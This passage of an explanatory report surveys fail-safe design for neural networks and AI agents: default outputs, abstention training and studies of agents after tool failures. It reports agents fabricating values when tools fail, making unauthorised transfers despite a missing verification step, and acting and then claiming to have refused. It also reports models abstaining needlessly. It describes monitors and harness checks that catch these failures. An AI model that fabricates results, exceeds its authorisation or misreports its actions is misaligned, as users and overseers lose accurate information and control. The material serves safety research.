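Even a complete return to the default would not make a network fail safe, because the default depends on the training data and the loss. Suppose 90% of the training images for an obstacle detector show a clear road. The optimal constant solution is then "clear road" with 90% confidence. As fog thickened and the signals faded, the detector would drift towards the most dangerous answer available, with fairly high confidence. Rocha and colleagues similarly note that, when a network predicts numbers, a plausible constant arouses less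 suspicion than a value that is obviously diverging.

A designer can choose the loss so that the default is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a system could either classify an image or abstain, meaning that it declined to answer. A right answer earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option and had the system take the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

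0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0. When an unfamiliar input pushes the predictions towards these averages, abstaining comes out on top.

The researchers compared the reward-predicting network with an ordinary classifier on four image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and its lead over the classifier grew. The classifier was not trained with an option to abstain and never did so. The reward-predicting network also came fairly close to an ideal version whose confidence the researchers had adjusted using the unfamiliar images themselves. The researchers did not claim that their method of abstaining was the best, and an adversarial input that strengthens the network's signals could presumably defeat it.

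The same rewards can produce a bad default on other data. If 90% of the images show a clear road, always answering "clear" earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, which beats abstaining. The penalty for a wrong "clear" would have to exceed 9 before abstaining became the default. Whoever sets these numbers is making a safety decision and has to revisit it if the mix of training data changes. Abstaining must also lead to a safe outcome, which in a car depends on the fallback that takes over.

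Language models also have defaults of this kind. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Finetuning is a second round of training on examples of the desired answers. The examples that required facts the model had not learned in the first round set its default. In one test, the correct answers to the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the finetuning data were always B or C. On other unfamiliar questions, the finetuned model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C. In another test, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to new questions outside its knowledge. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not have this effect. Rewarding a model for abstaining can shift its default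 similarly.

Many newer language models also accept images, so a simple test is to remove the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) did this with four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5). Without any images, they kept about 70 to 80% of their accuracy on benchmarks meant to measure visual ability, partly because a model can answer some of the questions from their wording alone. For safety, the accuracy matters less than that the models answered at all, and in the same form as if they had the image.

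*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces this behaviour to training. A model that ignores the image has almost as low a loss as one that uses it, and the training data contain no examples with a missing image. According to the paper, the model fills in the most likely image for the question, based on its training data, and then answers about that image. This resembles the optimal constant solution, except that the default varies with the question. This default is also biased, because people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy. A model asked about a missing medical scan could therefore describe disease. The paper argues that more data of the same kind would not help, because such data never penalise the behaviour.

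### Guaranteed low confidence

Some designs do make a network less confident on inputs far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, an older design in which each unit responds only to inputs near a particular point. When an input is far from all those points, every unit's output is close to zero and the classes get almost equal probabilities.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtained a similar guarantee for ReLU networks. They added two estimates to an ordinary classifier: *a*, how densely the training images lie around the input, and *b*, how densely a broad collection of other images lies there. If the classifier gives class *y* a probability *q*(*y*) and there are *M* classes, the combined output is

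*p*(*y*) = (*a* × *q*(*y*) + *b* / *M*) / (*a* + *b*)

Meinke and Hein combine a classifier's confidence with two estimated densities, *a* for familiar inputs and *b* for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is 99% confident. The combined confidence is 98% if *a* is 99 times *b*, but 11% if *b* is 99 times *a*, which is barely above the 10% each class would get from an even spread. Both densities are sums of bell curves, and Meinke and Hein require the curves for *a* to be narrower. Far from the data, *a* therefore shrinks much faster than *b*, and every class's probability approaches 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of classes. They give a formula for the distance beyond which no probability can exceed 1/*M* by more than a chosen margin.

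They also proved that the network's confidence stays low throughout neighbourhoods around images of random noise, and then searched those neighbourhoods for images that would make other methods overconfident. Each of the nine methods they compared failed on at least one of five datasets. The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly, with an error rate of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network.

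The guarantee applies only to the network's confidence. The network ranks the classes in the same order, so a system that acts on the top class behaves as before. Another component has to detect the low confidence and start the fallback, and detectors of out-of-distribution inputs can also make errors.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that the earlier method also gives no meaningful guarantee for inputs that resemble the training data. Their example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range was enough to make the earlier network overconfident. Their training method calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence for all changes of that size and pushes the limit down. For the chimpanzee, it guaranteed that no class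 could exceed 22.7% confidence.

That limit holds for one photograph and its close variants. The method does not guarantee a low limit for another unfamiliar photograph, though tests on datasets outside its training gave encouraging results. A pedestrian in an unusual costume is hard for both approaches, because nearly all the pixels show an ordinary street and the image as a whole resembles the training data.

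## What do AI agents do when a tool fails or a task cannot be done?

An AI agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but its tool returned only half of the rows and gave no error message. The agent reported the total of those rows, 32,000.00, without any sign of a problem. The correct figure was $48,750. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes this run, one of 2,100 in which the researchers made a tool fail.

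An agent can usually fail safe by stopping and saying that it could not do the task. This is better than being fail-silent, because the user learns that the work isn't done. One exception is an agent that stops after cancelling a flight but before booking the replacement, which leaves the traveller stranded. In most office tasks, though, an honest "I could not get this figure" harms no one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often agents give that answer.

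### Visible and invisible failures

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They then caused one of nine kinds of fault, such as a timeout, a locked database, a denied permission or a truncated result. Every task had another route to the right answer, so a capable agent could often recover. The agents ran on four language models: a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

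The agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of runs. In 37.1% they gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. In the other 17.3% they fabricated, stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact, so almost a third of the failures looked like successes. The true fabrication rate is probably a little higher, because in about 200 of the runs the planned fault never occurred or made no difference.

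A model's skill at the tasks poorly predicted how often it fabricated. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in similar shares of runs (68% and 63%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19%. The kind of fault mattered somewhat more than the model. Agents fabricated in 15% of runs when the operating system refused access to a file, and in 38% when a tool returned only part of the data. Kaynar and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35% of those runs when the data was incomplete and in 16% when the tool returned an explicit refusal.

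Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried once or not at all. This is evidence against the idea that agents mostly invent answers after many failed attempts, when they are running out of steps. The comparison is weakened by the fact that incomplete data never fails visibly, so those runs all fall into the group with few retries. The result still fits Kaynar and colleagues' explanation that the agent accepts the bad data when it first arrives and so never starts to recover.

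Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied only what a model does after a tool responds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The model had to call the tool, and the result was always unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or declined for an invented reason, such as claiming that the model cannot access account balances when it has a tool for looking them up.

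The rate of dishonest responses depended on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, it was 10.2% across 688 questions. With a prompt like one a company might write, which instructed the model to base its answer on the value from the tool, it was 14.1%, and nearly all of those responses contained fabricated values. With the prompt that comes with CrewAI, an open-source framework for building agents, it was 24.7%, but that figure comes from a simpler test, so it isn't directly comparable.

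Dishonesty depended far more on whether the tool reported its failure. When the tool returned an error, the company-style prompt led to no dishonest responses. When it reported success but put "[REDACTED]" where the value should have been, 45.3% of responses were dishonest.

The two studies' findings on truncated results seem to conflict. Truncation caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' study but only 3.5% dishonest responses in Sethi and colleagues'. The difference probably arises because Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas an agent can still compute a total from half a revenue table. An agent seems most likely to fabricate when the faulty result still looks like an answer, as a neural network's wrong output does.

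Sethi and colleagues' main results come from one model. A larger model from the same family labelled the responses, only 30 of which were also checked by a human. Three other models also fabricated more often with the company-style prompt than with the neutral one.

### How real tools fail

Researchers chose the faults behind these percentages, so the percentages do not show how often deployed agents fabricate. That rate depends on how often real tools fail and in what ways. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied this through bug reports. They collected 57,240 discussion threads about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Among the failures they could classify, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing responses.

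This is fairly reassuring, since agents handle explicit errors best. But bug reports over-represent failures that persist and that others can reproduce. They probably under-represent wrong results, because people don't report results they believe are correct.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) looked for such wrong results by sending plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned an apparently normal answer to at least one of these requests. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. An agent can easily make this kind of mistake when the documentation is out of date.

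Iannillo and colleagues also injected faults, in the proportions they had found, across 25 tasks, two open models from OpenAI and three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion, though the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest difference.

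Their score measures the quality of the answer, so an honest report of failure probably scores badly too. This means the score can't show how often the agents fabricated. In 6% of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Nearly as many runs without faults ended the same way, so faults were not the main cause.

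### Tasks that an agent should decline

Sometimes an agent should not go ahead even though every tool works, because the instructions or the records are contradictory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents can tell when not to proceed. In each pair, the first task is acceptable and the second differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

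None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models handled 80.6% of the acceptable tasks correctly but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They did relatively well when a tool had failed or was missing, passing 61% of pairs on average, and worst when evidence conflicted, passing 28%. In one such case, a file's own description gave its version as 2024, but an official register listed 2025. No tool returns an error in this situation, so the agent has to detect the contradiction itself.

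An agent needs to be more cautious when its actions change something, but the models were only slightly more cautious with such tasks. They declined in 63% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of tasks that required only information.

On tasks that agents should have declined, the agent went ahead in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, it took no action but did not say so, which does no direct harm but may leave the user thinking the work is done. In the rarest and worst outcome, at 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. Several models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which was too late to help the traveller.

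Agents often fail despite already having the information they need. In 74% of failures on problems that came to light only during the work, a tool's result had contained the warning sign and the agent continued anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 in the simulation after acknowledging that the required verification tool was missing. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that improvises around a failure may also drop a check from the original plan, such as a scan for sensitive data before an upload.

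Language models generated the tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated at least 94% of them as well designed.

An earlier benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found a similar weakness in models that only answer questions. It tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not given. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

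However, Kaynar and colleagues found in 2026 that written reasoning helps agents. When they made the same agents act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Their experiment switched reasoning off in a given agent, whereas the other experiment compared models with different training. But Kirichenko and colleagues also found that letting one of their reasoning models think for longer did not make it decline more often, and on some questions it declined less. Perhaps reasoning helps more when there is a tool result to examine than when the model has to notice that something is missing.

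Newer models can get better at correctly declining tasks, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the share of tasks correctly declined rose by 13 percentage points across generations of Claude and by 22 across generations of Gemini. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks but worse at declining them.

### What a sentence in the prompt can change

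Some of these failures are easy to reduce. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to write a status line before its answer, marked OK if the tool had returned a usable value and FAILED if it had not. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 questions, 92 had a better outcome and one had a worse outcome. The instruction also worked, though less completely, when added to the prompts of three agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas set aside for testing.

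Telling the model only to verify the result, without giving it a status to report, lowered the rate to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked a named alternative to answering. They examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

Ordinary software can also read the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, it almost always then reported the failure honestly, but it fabricated in nearly half of the responses where it left the line out. A program could therefore treat a missing line as a failure, just as a railway signal treats a missing current.

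Dip and colleagues found a similar effect with a harder problem. Their agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, using a tool that ignored or misread some of the conditions. The tool returned an ordinary-looking number, and agents built on seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. That figure alone is weak evidence about the agents, because nothing in the tool's response could have revealed the fault. But they still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs when software told them that the number had failed a consistency check. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%.

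So these models could use the warning, but by default they gave a number. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Part of the cause may be training that rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance. A model that doesn't decline under an ordinary prompt may still be able to.

Relying on prompts alone is risky for two reasons. The 18.2% figure is an average across seven models whose rates ranged from 0% to 59%, so a developer who changes the model may lose the benefit. Permission to decline also works only if something has exposed the fault. Without the consistency check, 73.3% of the counts were wrong even when the prompt allowed agents to decline. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when agents were refused permission, but went from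 38% to 40% when data was incomplete, because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

Every question in the status line test had a failed tool, so a prompt that produced FAILED every time would have scored perfectly. The improvement therefore does not show how often the added instruction would lead a model to reject a good result.

### Taking the decision away from the model

Dip and colleagues conclude that only enforcement outside the model is reliable across models. Their system, SilentGuard, is part of the harness, the ordinary software that runs an agent's tool calls. It tests each result against a rule that any correct tool must obey and withholds the value if the test fails twice. For counts, the rule is

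*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

where *N* is the number that the tool returns. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 blood samples, 45 of them frozen. A correct tool returns 45 for the frozen blood samples and 75 for the others, which add up to 120. A tool that ignores the second condition returns 120 both times, and the sum of 240 exposes the fault. The harness sends the extra queries itself, and the agent cannot report a count that has not passed.

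The table gives the share of runs that ended in a wrong count when the tool had a hidden fault. The last three columns show results for OpenAI models.

| Protection | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to decline | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
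| Harness withholds the value | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did well with a warning alone, so some stronger models may need less enforcement. But the other two OpenAI models gave many wrong counts even with permission to decline. Warnings also lowered the three models' average accuracy on tasks without any fault, from 92.1% to 71.8%. With the harness in control, their accuracy on these tasks was 98.1%.

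Another comparison supports enforcement. A separate language model used the results of the consistency check to judge whether each count was suspect. The share of wrong answers was 71.2% when the agent received this verdict only as advice, and 6.1% when the harness blocked the counts the model had flagged. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from removing the agent's choice about whether to follow the verdict.

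SilentGuard makes the agent fail-safe in the strict sense, because the agent stops performing its function, but the task still fails for a researcher who needs a number. In runs with a hidden fault, the open models with SilentGuard answered "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

The rule also misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent. If a search for "liver" also matches "liverwort", the two groups still add up to the total. After finishing the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

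A weaker kind of check compares the agent's answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built such a monitor, which also used a second language model to correct the agent during the task. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38% to 32% when the tools returned incomplete data. An answer such as 32,000 passes the check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch the error, the monitor would have needed information from outside the tool's result, such as the number of rows in the full table.

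Withholding a result protects the user only if the harm would come from believing it. When a tool sends money or deletes a file, the harness has to check the request before the tool runs. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have declined, and the transfers failed only because the account held too little money.

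## Can a model be trained to choose a safe fallback?

The harness built by Dip and colleagues stops a wrong count only because someone wrote a rule that correct counts satisfy. Most tasks have no such rule. A model that fell back whenever it was likely to fail would protect users in those tasks too, but the usual ways of training and testing models reward attempting the task anyway.

### Why guessing pays

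*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam in which a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a 5% chance of naming someone's birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

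"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with made-up facts.

Comparing models only on accuracy can favour those that guess over those that decline when unsure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines. The paper also describes a test of a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers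 disagreed. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A coding agent then gains nothing by undoing its changes and reporting that it is stuck, whereas another try might succeed. Other parts of training can counteract this incentive, as GPT-5-mini's caution suggests.

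### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose success earns 1, an error earns 0 and the fallback earns *c*, a number between 0 and 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its average reward is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The fallback always earns a reward of *c*, so an attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0.8, the model should attempt a task only if that chance is above 80%.

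Developers can also express this as a penalty. If success earns 1, the fallback 0 and an error −*k*, an attempt pays when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

A penalty of 4 gives a threshold of 4/5, the same as *c* = 0.8. The two schemes are equivalent, because subtracting 0.8 from the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 and dividing by 0.2 gives 1, 0 and −4. Kang and colleagues used these rewards for their abstaining image classifier.

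The confidence threshold for acting should depend on the harm an error would do. If a wrong deletion is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, the agent needs to be 99% sure before deleting. The fallback may also do harm, as when a car stops in a motorway lane. If an error is *k* times as bad as a correct action is good, and the fallback is *f* times as bad, the threshold falls to (*k* − *f*) / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 4 and *f* = 1 it is 60%, and if the fallback is as harmful as an error, it is zero. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working because shutting them down is roughly as harmful as an error.

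Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when errors are heavily penalised. On tests with such rules, GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini. But the rule is useful only if the model can estimate its own chance of success, which training also has to teach.

### How the obvious reward fails

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that the obvious training method, ordinary reinforcement learning with the three rewards 1, *c* and 0, can teach a model to fall back every time.

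The first demonstration used a small neural network that steers through mazes on a 15 × 15 grid. The network succeeds if it reaches the goal within 50 steps, which is always possible, and makes an error if it hits a wall or runs out of time. The fallback is to go to a safe square along a passage that is always clear. With a fallback reward of 0.4, networks trained with two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO, stopped solving mazes and went to the safe square every time.

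At the start, the network reached the goal in roughly 20% of attempts. Going to the safe square therefore earned about twice as much reward as trying for the goal, so training favoured it. By the threshold rule, this was the right choice for the network's ability at the time. But the network could have become better at solving mazes with more practice, which it stopped getting once it always went to the safe square.

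Adjusting the fallback reward helped little. With RLOO and a fallback reward of 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2 it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it ended up falling back every time.

The mathematics explains why the network can't easily recover. Training adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. When the model almost always falls back, the gradient is

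(1 − *c*) × *P*(success) × *g*(success) − *c* × *P*(error) × *g*(error)

Here *P* is the probability of an outcome and *g* is the direction that makes that outcome more likely. Both probabilities are close to zero, so training barely adjusts the model, even if the direction is good.

### An objective that keeps success in reach

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

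(1 − *c*) × log *P*(success) + *c* × log *P*(no error)

"No error" includes both success and fallback. If *c* is 0, only success counts, and if *c* is 1, only avoiding errors counts.

The logarithm makes rare successes matter. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.001 to the average reward for success, but it adds 0.69 to the logarithm, as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. In the gradient, the logarithm divides by *P*(success) and so cancels the factor that was close to zero:

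(1 − *c*) × *g*(success) − *c* × [*P*(error) / (1 − *P*(error))] × *g*(error)

When the model nearly always falls back, the second term disappears but the first keeps its full size. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient also stays above zero when the model nearly always makes errors.

Training estimates these probabilities from a batch of attempts at the same problem. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and 64 attempts produce 4 successes, 16 fallbacks and 44 errors. Under the plain reward, each success gets 2.5 times as much credit as a fallback. GracefulRL divides 0.6 equally among the 4 successes and 0.4 equally among the 20 attempts without an error. Each success then gets 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17 and each fallback gets 0.02, so a success counts 8.5 times as much. These figures leave out a small smoothing term in the full method.

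The proof assumes that some change to the parameters would still make success more likely, and uses exact probabilities. If every attempt in a batch is a fallback, the batch contains nothing to learn from. GracefulRL itself collapsed in the maze when *c* was 0.8 and each update used 16 or 32 attempts. With 64, it still solved some mazes.

The new objective also differs from the threshold rule. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability *s*, and the model can choose only how often to try. The objective is highest if the model always tries when *s* is at least *c*, and otherwise tries a fraction (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2, it should try a quarter of the time, whereas the threshold rule would have it never try. The extra attempts help the model keep learning, but after training they cause errors. On problems the model never solves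 during training, the objective only pushes it away from errors, so it can still learn to choose the fallback almost every time.

### Mathematics and Minesweeper

For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The fallback was to answer "I don't know", but nobody labelled any problem as too hard. Each problem came with one of five instructions, from always attempting an answer (*c* = 0) to avoiding guesses (*c* = 0.8), so each model learned five degrees of caution.

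On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the larger model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly with the boldest instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious one. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers it stopped giving were wrong.

Even so, the cautious model was well short of 80% reliability. The bold version's error rate of 79.1% means it solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious model solved at most 17.8%, and at least a third of its answers were wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4, the cautious model would score at most 17.8 − 4 × 8.9 = −17.8 points on 100 problems, while a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0. The bold version would score below −295, so the training removed most of the harm, but a developer can't assume that a model trained with *c* = 0.8 is right 80% of the time when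 it answers.

GracefulRL still did better than the alternatives. One alternative trains a model to state its confidence and discards answers when that confidence is below a chosen level. GracefulRL solved more problems with fewer errors than this method across the mathematics tests. Another alternative ties the fallback reward to the model's current success rate, but the larger model's fallback rate rose to about 30% and then suddenly dropped below 0.5%. Plain RLOO with *c* = 0.4 made the smaller model abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success with 58% abstention.

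The written reasoning sometimes gives sensible grounds for abstaining. In a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, the model found that the product of two whole numbers would have to be 5/3. It noted that this was impossible, concluded that it had probably made a mistake and answered "I don't know".

Arora and colleagues used Minesweeper to test a model on a series of irreversible actions. The player uncovers squares on a grid, with numbers showing how many neighbouring squares hide mines, and uncovering a mine ends the game. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 6 × 6 boards with six mines and tested it on 500 new boards, with a limit of 12 turns. Clearing the board counted as success, and running out of turns without hitting a mine counted as the fallback. The model could safely use up a turn by choosing a square that was already open.

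| Training method | Fallback reward *c* | Boards cleared | Mines hit or other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With *c* = 0.5, the model made fewer errors and cleared more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safe led it to positions from which it could finish more easily. The choice of boards probably contributed too. All of them could be solved without guessing, so caution conflicted less with success than it would in a game where the player sometimes has to take a risk.

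The model rewarded only for success made most of its errors in the second half of the game. By then it often had little chance of clearing the board in time, and a safe finish earned nothing, so a risky move had a higher expected reward. An agent running out of steps on a real task has the same incentive if its training rewarded only success.

### From games to real tasks

In all three experiments, the fallback was safe by design. The network could always reach the safe square, "I don't know" was always an allowed answer, and the Minesweeper player could always waste a turn. A car has no guaranteed safe fallback. Stopping is harmless on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and a single value of *c* cannot represent both cases. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the right fallback may be hard for developers to specify and may differ greatly between fields.

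Training also needs a reliable way to tell success from error. A program can check a competition answer or a Minesweeper board, but it would have more trouble checking the revenue total that an agent computed from half a table. If the program accepted that total, training would reward the agent for a wrong answer.

Arora and colleagues used language models with at most 4 billion parameters and did not test coding agents or long tasks. They used questions from AbstentionBench to test whether caution learned in mathematics carries over to other subjects. Their measure was the F1 score, which is high when a model declines most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. The score rose from 0.472 with *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 with *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a similar model without this training. This is encouraging, but the effect varied between datasets, and a better average does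 not guarantee that the model will choose the fallback on any particular kind of unfamiliar task.

### Shorter reasoning

Another approach rewards a model for stopping once it notices that a question can't be answered. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. They typically mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning and often answered anyway.

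Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore deducted part of the reward for reasoning that continued past that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is now the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40 receives 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12 instead, it receives about 0.92.

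The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points across three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%). Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Rewarding only correct responses also improved abstention, with a similar loss of accuracy, so the clearest benefit of the extra reward term is shorter reasoning.

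This method needs more supervision than GracefulRL, because the training data must mark which questions are unanswerable and a second language model must find the sentence that mentions the missing information. It also teaches a narrower skill, since a model can learn to spot a missing number without learning to recognise when a fully specified problem is too hard for it. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that the results may not transfer to other subjects, prompts or tasks.

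### Abstaining because the option is there

A model may also abstain for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is to be right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu et al., 2026) tested three models on logic questions whose answer was always true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding an extra option to ordinary four-answer multiple-choice questions made little difference.

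When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing alone would give 50%, and a model with a 66% chance of success should abstain under a threshold of 80%. The written reasoning is stronger evidence, because in 40.6% of these abstentions it reached the correct answer and the model still chose "Unknown".

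When asked to explain their abstentions, the models attributed at least 94.6% of them to the question being unanswerable, although every question had an answer. A model's stated reason for falling back is therefore weak evidence that it has recognised its own limits.

GracefulRL ties abstention to results more closely, because a model loses reward when it abstains on problems it can solve. But every prompt also gave "I don't know" as an option, and how cautious the model is depends on a sentence in the prompt. To test whether such a model falls back for the right reasons, a developer has to change the wording while keeping the tasks the same, and count needless fallbacks as well as errors.

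## Can a malfunction be detected in time?

A model trained to fall back when unsure must still estimate its own chance of success, and the estimate can be wrong. Engineers therefore add a monitor, whose coverage is the share of dangerous malfunctions it detects in time. For the car approaching a pedestrian 30 metres away, "in time" meant detecting the miss and applying the brakes within about 1.2 seconds.

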